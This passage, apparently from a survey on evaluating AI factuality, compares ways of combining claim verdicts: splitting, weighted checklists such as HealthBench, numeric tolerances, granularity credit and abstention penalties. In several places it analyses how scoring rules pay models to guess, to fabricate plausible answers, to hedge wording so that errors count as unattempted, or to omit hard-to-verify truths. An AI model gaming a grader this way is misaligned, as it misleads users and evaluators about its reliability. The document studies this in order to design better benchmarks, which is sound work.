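| ASQA | Incomplete | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| QAMPARI | Incomplete | 97.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 98.3% |

Splitting the candidate was the worst method for detecting incomplete answers, especially with weaker judges. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. A list of the claims an answer makes doesn't include what the answer leaves out. For false answers, splitting the candidate did at least as well as judging it whole with all four judges Zhang tried, and significantly better with two of them.

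Splitting the reference scored nearly perfectly partly because Zhang made the incomplete answers by removing half of the reference's answers, which creates exactly the gaps this method looks for. Zhang also labeled 60 candidates by hand and accepted nine ASQA answers that were correct but incomplete. Opus 4.6 matched 54 of these labels when it split the candidate, 52 when it judged the candidate as a whole, and 50 when it split the reference. These differences are too small to rank the methods, but they show that the right choice depends on whether "supported" means correct or complete.

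Zhang's judges already had the evidence, and in that situation splitting a short claim usually helps little. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but cost two to four times as much. Liu and colleagues found that judging short claims whole worked better than all three splitting methods they tried, including their own. Their method was sometimes too strict because it failed the whole claim if any part was rejected.

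Splitting a claim helps more when each part gets its own evidence. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised the F1 score for claim verdicts by 0.06 on one dataset when the evidence matched each part. Splitting made almost no difference there when every part got the same evidence, and on another dataset it lowered the score by 0.07. For the Oslo company, a separate search for the number of employees could turn up an annual report that a search for the whole profile would miss.

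## Should some parts of a claim count more than others?

Per-claim grading gives every claim the same weight, however well an extractor splits the answer. Ning, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *MAD-Fact*, show the problem with two answers to a question about China's largest ethnic minority. The first correctly names the Zhuang but puts their population at over 18 million, when it is over 19 million. The second names the Han, who are the majority, and then makes three true statements about them. Each answer contains four claims, one of them false. Per-claim grading gives both answers 0.75 and all-or-nothing grading gives both 0, although only the second gets the question wrong.

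Weighted grading can give the two answers different scores. If the name of the group has a weight of 5 and every other claim a weight of 1, the Zhuang answer scores 7/8, or 0.88, and the Han answer 3/8, or 0.38. A false claim lowers the score by its share of the total weight. With equal weights that share is 1/n, where n is the number of claims, so a wrong central fact lowers the score less when the answer contains more claims.

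### How well scores detect a wrong central fact

Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, built a test set of such errors, called VITALERRORS, from 6,733 questions. Of these, 3,000 have a single answer, such as who wrote a song, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph. It then wrote two altered versions of its answer, one without the most important information and one with the key fact changed and the rest left alone. In an answer about Geronimo, for example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux". (The same sentence still goes on to place him among the Chiricahua Apache, so some altered answers contradict themselves.)

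The VITAL metrics add a step to FActScore. GPT-4o reads the question and the list of claims and labels each claim vital, okay or less important, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. This is equivalent to weighted grading with a weight of 1 for vital claims and 0 for the rest. VITAL recall is the share of vital facts from the source documents that the answer covers. Each metric also has a response-level version, which records only whether any vital claim is unsupported (for precision) or any vital fact is missing (for recall).

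These are the results for the single-answer questions:

| Measure | Unaltered | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

Falsifying the key fact lowered FActScore by only 6 points. The answers averaged 22 claims, so one false claim should lower the score by about 4.5 points, and the change evidently made slightly more than one claim false. VITAL precision fell by 24 points because an answer had only four or five vital claims.

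The response-level check detected falsified facts best because it flags an answer for a single unsupported vital claim. It applies all-or-nothing grading to the vital claims alone, and is as harsh as grading every claim that way. If half the answers were falsified and half were unaltered, a third of the answers it flagged would be unaltered. Some of those probably contain GPT-4o's own mistakes, and others may be false alarms.

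Neither kind of precision noticed when the key fact was missing, but VITAL recall fell by almost half.

On open-ended questions, weighting helped much less. Falsifying an answer lowered FActScore by 4.8 points and VITAL precision by 7.3. GPT-4o labeled 11 of the 29 claims in a typical answer as vital, and it is hard to say which fact in a biography is key. The test may also overstate VITAL's advantage, because GPT-4o chose both which fact to falsify and which claims were vital, and human readers might have chosen differently.

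### Where the weights come from

Wanner and colleagues recommend taking importance into account but admit it is "not entirely clear where the weight values come from". They think the values should reflect what users want and may depend on the topic or the type of question. They also tried weights that fall in equal steps from the most important claim to the least, which separated good answers from altered ones less well than the response-level checks. Such weights assume that every claim matters more than the next one down, but they still give the top claim less than twice the share it has under equal weights. If n claims have weights n, n − 1, …, 1, the top claim's share is 2/(n + 1), so in a 22-claim answer it rises from 4.5% to 8.7%.

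Ning and colleagues let other models decide. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3 Opus act as experts and each answer the question. The system splits their answers into claims, merges those with the same meaning and counts how many experts made each one. A claim has a weight of 4 if all three experts made it, 3 if two did and 2 if only one did. The scores are then:

weighted precision = weight of the answer's true claims / weight of all its claims

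weighted recall = min(weight of the answer's true claims / (γ × weight of all expert claims), 1)

The experts' pooled claims include more than a good answer needs, so γ can lower the target for full recall. The tests used γ values of 1 and 0.8.

But how often models mention a fact is different from how much it matters. Suppose someone asks whether the Oslo company would be a reliable supplier. All three experts might mention that it is in Norway, one might mention that it lost a major lawsuit, and none might know that it filed for bankruptcy last week. The location would have twice the weight of the lawsuit, and an answer that omitted the bankruptcy would lose nothing. Models that learned from similar text are likely to share such gaps.

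The method also has trouble with false claims. It defines weights only for claims that an expert made, and good experts will rarely say that the Han are China's largest minority. So it does not determine how much to deduct for the kind of error that motivated it. VITAL avoids this problem by labeling claims regardless of whether they are true.

To check the weighted F1 score, Ning and colleagues had two people rate models' answers to 50 questions. The ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the score (p = 0.036). These values are consistent with a comparison across the nine models they tested. If that is how they calculated the correlation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.93. They don't report a correlation for an unweighted score, so the check does not show that the weights helped.

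*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) takes its reference facts from retrieved documents. A language model rates each fact for relevance to the question and importance to the topic, and the two ratings determine its weight in recall. The bankruptcy would count if the search found it, even if no model had mentioned it.

Evidence is mixed on whether better weights improve grading. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model compares criteria in pairs to decide which matter more, and the resulting weights beat equal weights on all four benchmarks. Increasing the ratio between weights beyond 2 hardly changed accuracy, which suggests the order of importance matters more than the exact values. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and verdicts fixed, changed only how they were weighted and combined, and found no consistent improvement.

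### Points, penalties and compensation

Experts can also set the weights directly. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations from OpenAI, 262 physicians wrote criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. Positive criteria describe what a good response does, and negative ones describe mistakes. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) gives the formula for one conversation:

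score = sum of points for all criteria met / sum of all positive points

A response that makes the mistake described in a negative criterion "meets" that criterion and loses points. HealthBench divides the response's points by the total positive points available (normalization), so a perfect response scores 1 however long its checklist is. A bad response can score below 0. HealthBench averages the scores over all conversations and then clips the average, raising it to 0 if it is negative.

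Clipping each response's score at zero before averaging can give a higher result than clipping the average. Scores of −0.6 and 0.8 average 0.1, but clipping each score first raises the average to 0.4. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, clip each response's score in their version of the scoring algorithm, so their results may not be comparable with others. *LiveMedBench* (2026), another medical benchmark, also clips each response's score, by design. *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark, does not clip its severity-weighted score, because a floor at zero would hide the mistakes that negative criteria are meant to catch.

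Ravichandran and colleagues give an example in which a hemophilia patient keeps bleeding and has falling blood pressure. A response earns 10 points for saying early on to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for giving specific doses of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it never directs the user to emergency help. Their assistant, Dr. Info, mentioned fluids but gave no doses and did not say to call for help, so it scored (7 − 10)/25 = −0.12. If it had included the doses, it would have scored (7 + 8 − 10)/25 = 0.20, which is positive even though the response would still have left out the emergency call.

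This checklist has an unusually large deduction for leaving out the emergency call, since the response loses the 10 points for including it and another 10 as a penalty. On longer checklists, a dangerous error can affect the score much less. Suppose a checklist has ten positive criteria worth 5 points each and a penalty of 10 for recommending a drug the patient is allergic to. A response that meets all ten criteria but recommends the drug scores (50 − 10)/50 = 0.80, which is higher than the 0.70 for a safe response that meets seven.

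Any score that adds up points allows this kind of compensation. A penalty of 10 lowers the score by 10/P, where P is the total of the positive points, so adding positive criteria reduces the effect of every mistake even if the penalties stay the same. The same error lowers the score by 0.40 on a 25-point checklist but only 0.10 on a 100-point one.

A single criterion can also contain its own rule for combining parts. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark where some criteria award all their points for "at least one of the following" and others only for "all of the following". They split these criteria into separate items, divided the points equally and regraded the same responses. On the affected conversations, splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 points, and splitting the "all" criteria raised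 them by 19. Splitting both kinds lowered scores over the whole benchmark by at most 2.9 points and did not change the ranking of the six models.

### Protecting the vital part

An evaluator can give the vital part of a claim a large weight to limit how much the other parts can make up for getting it wrong. Let the vital part have weight w and the other parts have combined weight W. An answer that gets only the vital part right scores w/(w + W), and one that gets everything except the vital part right scores W/(w + W). So w must be larger than W to ensure that an answer that gets the vital part right always beats one that doesn't. Choosing any weight assumes that the evaluator can say how many side details are worth as much as the vital part.

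A veto sets the whole score to 0 if the vital part fails. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) use one in *GAPS*, a lung cancer benchmark. They criticize HealthBench for weighting its criteria without a transparent rationale, and they derive their own criteria from clinical guidelines. Responses earn credit for must-have, should-have and nice-to-have content and lose points for minor errors, but a critical error, such as recommending a contraindicated drug, reduces the score to 0. Under this rule, the response with the dangerous drug would drop from 0.80 to 0.

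A veto is justified only if nothing else in the answer could make up for the failure. Like all-or-nothing grading, it is also sensitive to the judge's false alarms. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, uses its veto only for violations such as tampering with a project's own tests. Other serious failures cap the score, for example at 0.60. That cap would put the response with the dangerous drug below the safe one.

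Separate reporting leaves the vital part out of the total and scores it on its own, as OpenAI did with its rate of major errors. *IatroBench* (2026) rates the harm from a response's false medical statements on a scale from 0 to 3 and separately checks whether the response covers six to eight critical actions. Chen and colleagues report the rate of critical errors alongside their scores. Claude Opus 4's rate rose from 3.3% on factual questions to 25% on the hardest questions, but that 25% represents only about four errors out of about 16 possible ones across seven questions.

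Separate reporting relies on readers to look at both numbers and make the trade-off themselves. It does not produce a single winner, and training on a weighted checklist still requires one number.

### When the ranking changes

Suppose each answer has one central claim and nine side claims. Model A gets 95% of central claims and 80% of side claims right, while Model B gets 80% of central claims and 90% of side claims right. For the veto, assume that errors in the central and side claims are independent.

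| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 81.5% | 89.0% |
| Central claim has weight 6 | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Central claim has weight 10 | 87.9% | 84.7% |
| Veto on the central claim, otherwise per-claim | 77.9% | 72.8% |
| Separate reporting (central / side) | 95% / 80% | 80% / 90% |

B leads by 0.10 per claim on the nine side claims and A leads by 0.15 on the central claim, so the models tie when the central claim has 9 × 0.10 / 0.15 = 6 times the weight of a side claim. A model that was better on both kinds of claim would win with any positive weights, so the choice of weights affects which model wins only when each model is better on a different kind of claim.

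Published rankings often change little when the weights change. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment banking tasks, weights its criteria 1, 3, 5 or 10. With equal weights, no model moved by more than one place. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), the same four models ranked highest under every combined score tried, but the order of the top three depended on the weights.

Changing the weights can flip close rankings, as it did in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026). Its rubric for Korean essays gives 40 points for content, 10 for organization and 50 for expression. Counting all three equally made two of the models, Solar and Llama 3.1, swap places.

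## How close to the truth must a part be?

Weights determine how much a failed part lowers the score, but someone first has to decide whether the part failed. This can be hard for quantities and dates, because an answer can be neither right nor plainly wrong. It can be slightly off, such as 5,200 employees when the Oslo company has 5,000. It can be true but imprecise, such as "founded in the 1990s" when the year was 1998. Or it can give a range, such as "between 4,500 and 5,500 employees".

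| Rule | "5,200 employees" | "Founded in the 1990s" | "Between 4,500 and 5,500 employees" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% relative tolerance | 1 | No single number to compare | No single number to compare |
| Accepted range in the answer key | 1 if the range includes 5,200 | 1 if the key allows the decade | Usually no credit |
| Graded credit | Less for a larger error | Less for a vaguer date | Less for a wider range |

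Exact match gives all three answers the same score as a wild guess of 50 employees.

### Tolerances and accepted ranges

A relative tolerance suits headcounts and revenues, but it works badly on scales with an arbitrary zero. A 1% tolerance on the year 1998 accepts any year from 1979 to 2017. A 5% tolerance on a boiling point of 206 °C allows an error of about 10 degrees, or about 24 if the grader converts the temperature to kelvin first.

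An evaluator can write an accepted range into each reference answer. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) give the boiling point of triphosgene as 206 °C and have the grader accept 203 to 206 °C. They also choose questions that state or strongly imply how detailed the answer should be, which makes answers that are true but not detailed enough less likely.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, set ranges by a general rule. Their benchmark has 1,000 short factual questions for models to answer from memory. The original SimpleQA required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, and the grading model often disagreed with itself about near misses. The new rule depends on the size of the true number:

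- Counts up to 50, and quantities that are exact by nature, need an exact match.
- Numbers from 51 to 10,000 get a margin of about 1%.
- Larger numbers get a margin of about 5%.

An answer for the Oslo company's headcount would need to be between 4,950 and 5,050, so 5,200 fails. If the company had 50,000 employees and the model wrote 52,000, the same 4% error would pass. The rule can also allow less precision than the question requires. One question asks for the "exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, which was 2,111,578, but the grader accepts answers that are off by 100,000.

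On the same 1,073 questions, the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4%. The score is an F1, which here combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. The increase is small partly because few questions ask for numbers (19%, according to Epoch AI's web page about the benchmark, *SimpleQA Verified*). Only 96 answers received a margin, and the increase corresponds to about 20 questions, so the ranges probably changed the verdict on about a fifth of the answers they could affect.

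Hedging a number can change its grade. In an example from the grading instructions, the accepted range is 118,000 to 122,000. An answer of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. An incorrect answer lowers the F1 score more than an unattempted one, so adding "around" to a wrong number improves the score.

### Partial credit

*SLEUTHBENCH* (Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find patterns that the researchers planted in tables of data. One type of question asks which column has an effect that rises and then falls, and at what value it peaks. The reference value is an estimate, the average of the peaks of two fitted curves, so the grader accepts values within 5% of it. It labels each response CORRECT, PARTIAL or INCORRECT.

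However, the reported accuracy counts only CORRECT responses. A model that names the right column but puts the peak 6% too high gets no credit, the same as one that names the wrong column. The six models' combined accuracy on questions about how columns affect an outcome was 41.9%, which does not show how many of the other responses were near misses.

In *Trust Before Fusion*, Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026) give partial credit when studying how models answer if the retrieved evidence contains false information. In an audit of 25 questions, a claim earned 1 if trusted evidence supported it, 0.5 if the evidence partly supported it, and 0 if it was unsupported or uncertain. Half credit keeps some information that a yes-or-no verdict loses, but it makes the overall score harder to interpret, because an answer with two supported claims and two unsupported ones scores 0.5, the same as one with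 four partly supported claims.

Eletter and colleagues give 0.25 to a whole answer that the judge finds uncertain, reasoning that a hedged answer still conveys something about the question, but they give nothing to an individual claim that is uncertain.

### A lenient scale with a strict cutoff

Alzubi, Provenzano and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSkill*, give credit according to the size of the error. Their system improves an AI agent by examining its failures and writing new instructions, called skills, to prevent them. During this process, it checks each numerical answer at five tolerances: 0, 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10%. A tolerance t has a weight of

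w = 1 / (1 + 20t)

so the weights are 1, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 and 0.33, for a total of 3.33. The score is the share of this total that comes from the tolerances the answer meets.

| Error | Weight earned | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 2.33 | 0.70 |
| 2% | 1.50 | 0.45 |
| 3% | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| 8% | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| More than 10% | 0 | 0 |

Only exact answers pass, because the system treats any score below 0.8 as a failure. The zero tolerance carries 30% of the weight, so an inexact answer can score at most 0.70. If the Oslo company had 5,012 employees and the agent rounded this to 5,000, the system would flag a failure and might write a new skill to fix it. Even an answer that is 8% off earns some credit, though, and this can still matter when the system chooses which version of the agent to keep.

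When an answer contains several numbers, grading is all-or-nothing. Every number must be within the tolerance, so the least accurate one determines the score. If an agent reports three years of revenue and gets two exactly right and one 3% wrong, it scores 0.25.

The OfficeQA test consists of questions about U.S. Treasury documents. Alzubi and colleagues require exact matches for their main results on this test, but they also report accuracy at other tolerances.

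| Allowed error | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 60.6% | 66.3% | 72.8% | 77.2% | 79.7% |
| Agent with combined skills | 68.1% | 70.8% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 82.4% |

Allowing an error of 0.1% raises the original agent's accuracy by almost 6 points, and nearly half of the answers it gets wrong under exact match count as correct when the tolerance is 10%. The benefit of the added skills shrinks from 7.5 points to 2.7 as the tolerance widens. The skills probably helped in large part by turning close answers into exact ones, which matters to an accountant but not to someone who needs a rough figure. Each version of the agent ran only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

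### True answers that are too coarse

A numerical tolerance doesn't help grade a less precise answer such as "the 1990s". Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, addressed this by accepting answers at several levels of detail. When they repeatedly asked ChatGPT for the birth date of Mark Bils, who was born on December 1, 1958, its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15 of that year. Exact match would give each answer 0, although the model seemed to know the year.

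Their method, GRANOLA QA, lists correct answers from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. An answer is accurate if it matches any level, and a separate score measures how informative it is:

informativeness = e^(−λ(i − 1))

where i is the level it matches (1 is the finest) and λ sets how quickly credit falls. With λ = 0.5, the three birthplaces earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

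When Google's PaLM 2 models answered normally, accepting coarser answers raised their accuracy by only about 5 points, because they usually gave specific answers even when those were wrong. The increase was nearly 20 points when the models sampled several answers and reported what these had in common, which for Bils would be "1958". Some of that increase may come from guessing. Yona and colleagues note that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name.

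### Vagueness and false precision

If a rule accepts any true answer, the safest answer is the vaguest one. If it accepts only the most detailed answer, a model that is unsure of the details does best by making them up. A better rule has to give more credit for detail and deduct points for errors.

Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, base the credit for a date on the width of the period it covers. For a correct answer that covers W years, the credit is

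G = log(1,000 / W) / log(1,000 × 365)

A correct answer earns 1 for giving the exact day, 0.54 for the year, 0.36 for the decade, 0.18 for the century and 0 for only the millennium. A wrong answer scores −1 and no answer scores 0.

Suppose a user asks when the Oslo company was founded. The model has a specific day in mind but gives it only a 20% chance of being right. It is 90% sure of the year, 98% sure of the decade and 99% sure of the century. Its expected scores are:

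| Answer | Only the exact day accepted | Any true answer accepted | Credit for detail, −1 for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | **0.20** | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Year | 0 | 0.90 | **0.39** |
| Decade | 0 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Century | 0 | **0.99** | 0.17 |

Exact match rewards naming a day that is probably wrong, and accepting any true answer rewards answering "the 20th century". The rule that weighs detail against errors rewards giving the year. Under this rule, naming the day would be best only if the model were at least 70% sure of it. If the penalty for an error were 3 points instead of 1, giving the decade would be best.

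Ellinger and Groh show that highly accurate answers can be of little use. They asked models for the birth and death dates of famous people. A small model, LFM2.5-1.2B, was accurate 14% of the time. Cutting all its dates to the century raised this to 87%, but its average score under the rule above was only 0.03. For another model, Ministral 3 3B, keeping only the year raised accuracy from 38% to 75%, so more than a third of its answers had the right year but the wrong month or day. When they trained Ministral to choose the level of detail itself, its accuracy was lower, at 70%, but its average score doubled from 0.15 to 0.30. The largest model they tested, Gemma 4 31B, did worse after this training than with a fixed cutoff at the year.

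For a hedged range such as "between 4,500 and 5,500 employees", statisticians use an interval score, where lower is better:

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance from the range to the truth

The distance is 0 if the range contains the truth, and α is the chance of a miss that the speaker allows. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each employee by which the range misses adds a penalty of 20 points. If there are actually 5,000 employees, "4,500 to 5,500" scores 1,000, the narrower "5,150 to 5,250" scores 100 + 20 × 150 = 3,100, and "1 to 100,000" scores 99,999. A speaker gets the best expected score from a range that leaves a 5% chance of a miss on each side.

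Long answers can also mix levels of detail. The system in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) checks how well the evidence supports each claim, then keeps the claim, replaces it with a coarser version or leaves it out. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) likewise makes uncertain claims less specific instead of deleting them. The usual scores for long answers don't penalize this loss of detail. If the Oslo answer said "thousands of people" instead of 5,200, its factual precision would rise from 0.80 to 1. F1@K would rise too, because it counts supported claims regardless of how informative they are.

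### When rounding is honest

A model that knows a company has 5,012 employees can honestly say "about 5,000", because readers expect that figure to be approximate. Rounding misleads when the model knows that the missing detail matters. For example, if a reader asks about a law that applies only to companies with at least 5,000 employees, and the company has 4,960, "about 5,000" hides the fact that the law doesn't apply.

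A precise figure can misrepresent the speaker's knowledge even if it is correct. "5,213 employees" suggests that the speaker has seen an actual count. If the model knows only that the company has a few thousand employees, the figure is a guess, but it would still score 1 for truth if it happened to be right. Adding "probably" helps only a little. As Ellinger and Groh point out, "probably March 10, 1879" does not show whether the doubt is about the day, the month or the year.

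An evaluator can look for false precision by asking the same question many times. Ellinger and Groh created their training examples by sampling 20 answers and keeping the most detailed value that at least 16 shared. If a model names a different day each time but always the same year, it can honestly state only the year, even if the year is wrong.

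## When does a rule pay a model to leave something out?

A model that is unsure of a detail can make it vaguer or leave it out. Leaving out a claim, or declining to answer at all, is called abstention. The reader loses some information but avoids a possible error. Every aggregation rule balances the two by setting, in effect, a minimum confidence. Including a claim raises the expected score only if its chance of being true is above that minimum.

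### The minimum confidence under each rule

Suppose an answer contains T claims, of which S are true on average, and the model could add one more claim that is true with probability p.

Under factual precision, the extra claim changes the expected score from S/T to (S + p)/(T + 1). The expected score rises only if p > S/T, meaning the new claim is more reliable than the average claim already in the answer.

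Net scoring gives one point for each true claim and deducts c points for each false one. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true changes the score by p − c(1 − p) points on average, which is a gain when p > c/(1 + c). A claim must therefore be more than 50% likely to be true to raise the expected score when the penalty is 1 point, and more than 75% likely when it is 3 points, whatever else the answer contains.

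If an answer makes T claims and S of them are true, its F1@K is 2S/(T + K) as long as S is less than K. Adding a claim that has probability p of being true changes the expected score to 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1). This is an improvement when p > S/(T + K), which is half the current F1@K.

Under all-or-nothing grading, adding a claim multiplies the chance of a perfect answer by the chance that the new claim is also true. That second chance can't be more than 1, so an optional claim never helps, and the best answer is the shortest one the evaluator allows.

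For example, suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to each of five unrelated claims about the Oslo company and 60% to a sixth, that the company has an office in Bergen.

| Rule | Minimum confidence | Score with five claims | Score with six |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | No confidence is enough | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Factual precision | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Net score, penalty 3 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
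| Net score, penalty 1 | 0.50 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| F1@10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.58 |

A claim lowers expected factual precision if it is less likely to be correct than the average claim in the answer. Deleting the least certain claim raises that average, which can put the next one below it. Expected precision is highest when the model states only its surest claim, or claims if several are tied.

F1@K has the opposite problem. Until an answer has K true claims, the minimum confidence at which adding a claim raises the expected score is half the current score. The score can't exceed 1, so any claim that is more likely true than false raises it, and so do many that are probably false. The untrained Llama model that Amatya and colleagues graded had an F1@K of 0.331 with the largest K. A biography with that score would gain from a claim with only a 17% chance of being accepted. Once the answer has K true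 claims, recall is full and the minimum confidence jumps to roughly the answer's precision.

If a model could make seven claims and was 99%, 95%, 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 20% sure of them, it would do best under factual precision to state only the first. Under net scoring, it should state the first four if the penalty is 3 and the first five if the penalty is 1. Under F1@10, it should state the first six.

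Giving a claim more weight doesn't change whether the model should include it. If the true claims in an answer have an expected weight of A out of a total of W, a new claim of weight w changes the weighted score by

w(p − A/W) / (W + w)

so the minimum confidence is the current weighted score, A/W. The claim's own weight only makes the gain or loss larger. The same holds for net scoring when a claim's weight multiplies both its reward and its penalty. Checklists like HealthBench can set the two separately. If the right dose of a drug earns 5 points and a dangerous dose loses 10, naming a dose pays only above 67% confidence. If no criterion covers the wrong dose, guessing is free.

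Strictly speaking, p is the probability that the grader will accept the claim. A model can therefore also gain by leaving out true claims that are hard to verify.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Many benchmarks ask questions with a single answer and give 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This is net scoring without a penalty, so the minimum confidence is zero. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that such grading helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave three different wrong dates. Under this grading, a random date has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. More generally, they prove that abstaining is never the best response under right-or-wrong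 grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the correct answer.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but developers compare their models on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine grade answers as right or wrong and treat "I don't know" as wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer containing a fabrication.

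Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points, while a correct answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. Putting this penalty into c/(1 + c) gives a minimum confidence of exactly t. A target of 50% corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 75% to 3 points and 90% to 9. (The paper gives the penalty for 75% as 2, but that would set the minimum at 67%.)

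The American SAT used to penalize wrong answers, and some Indian entrance exams have done so too. Kalai and colleagues want two changes to how AI researchers apply such penalties. The first is to tell the model the target. If the penalty isn't stated, a bold model scores best when the penalty is small and a cautious one scores best when it is large. If the penalty is stated, a model can adjust how readily it answers, so one model can be the best at every target. An evaluator can then test whether the model answers more selectively as the target rises, without asking it for a probability.

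The second change is to add targets to the main benchmarks, such as the coding test SWE-bench, instead of creating more hallucination tests. They expect a few special tests to have little influence while most leaderboards still reward guessing.

When an answer has several parts, instructions that state a confidence target should also specify whether it applies to each claim or to the whole answer. Kalai and colleagues count an answer with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they add that counting degrees of error would be natural. Suppose the target is 75% and a model is 95% sure of each of ten independent claims. The chance that all ten are true is only 60%, so the model would lose points on average by giving the full answer. It could give up to five claims without losing points on average, because the chance that all five are true is 77%. If the target applied to each claim separately,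 it could give all ten.

The argument shows how a model that maximizes its score would behave. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules, so they have not measured how much of the guessing comes from the benchmarks.

### How abstention changes the ranking

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post about the same research, compares two models on the SimpleQA benchmark. The first three rows are OpenAI's figures, and the rest follow from them.

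| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 46% | 24% |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Net score, penalty 1 | −4 | −51 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Any penalty above 0.04 points per error puts gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 point, a model that declined every question would score higher than both, because each was wrong more often than right.

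The comparison shows what an accuracy score can miss. But the two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so it can't establish that accuracy scores caused o4-mini to guess.

The F1 in the table, calculated as in SimpleQA Verified, has the same form as F1@K, with K as the number of questions and T as the number attempted. A guess therefore raises the expected F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that threshold is 15%, so the model can raise its expected F1 with answers that it expects to be wrong five times out of six.

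The FACTS Leaderboard also reports several scores for the same answers. Cheng and colleagues remark that guessing is the best strategy for accuracy, while accuracy on attempted questions encourages models to hedge, by which they mean not answering. This second score is like factual precision, but it counts questions instead of claims, so an extra attempt helps only if it is more likely to be right than the model's average attempt.

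| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted questions | F1 | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 57.6 | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 59.7 | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 24.2 | 67.6% |

o3 beats GPT-5 on accuracy and loses on the other two scores. GPT-5 mini is second to last of 15 models by accuracy but seventh by accuracy on attempted questions, because it attempted only a third of them. The leaderboard's main score is accuracy, the one that rewards guessing.

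### Scores that subtract errors

Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, designed its AA-Omniscience test to penalize guessing. At launch, the company wrote that grading without such a penalty gives models and the labs that train them a reason to attempt every question. It made an exception for tasks such as writing new software features, where an attempt that might fail can still be useful. At the time, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one.

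According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, and models answer from memory. The net score, in percentage points, uses a penalty of 1, so the minimum confidence is 50%. The company also reports accuracy and a "hallucination rate", defined as

incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)

A different model leads on each measure on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy (68%), and Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%).

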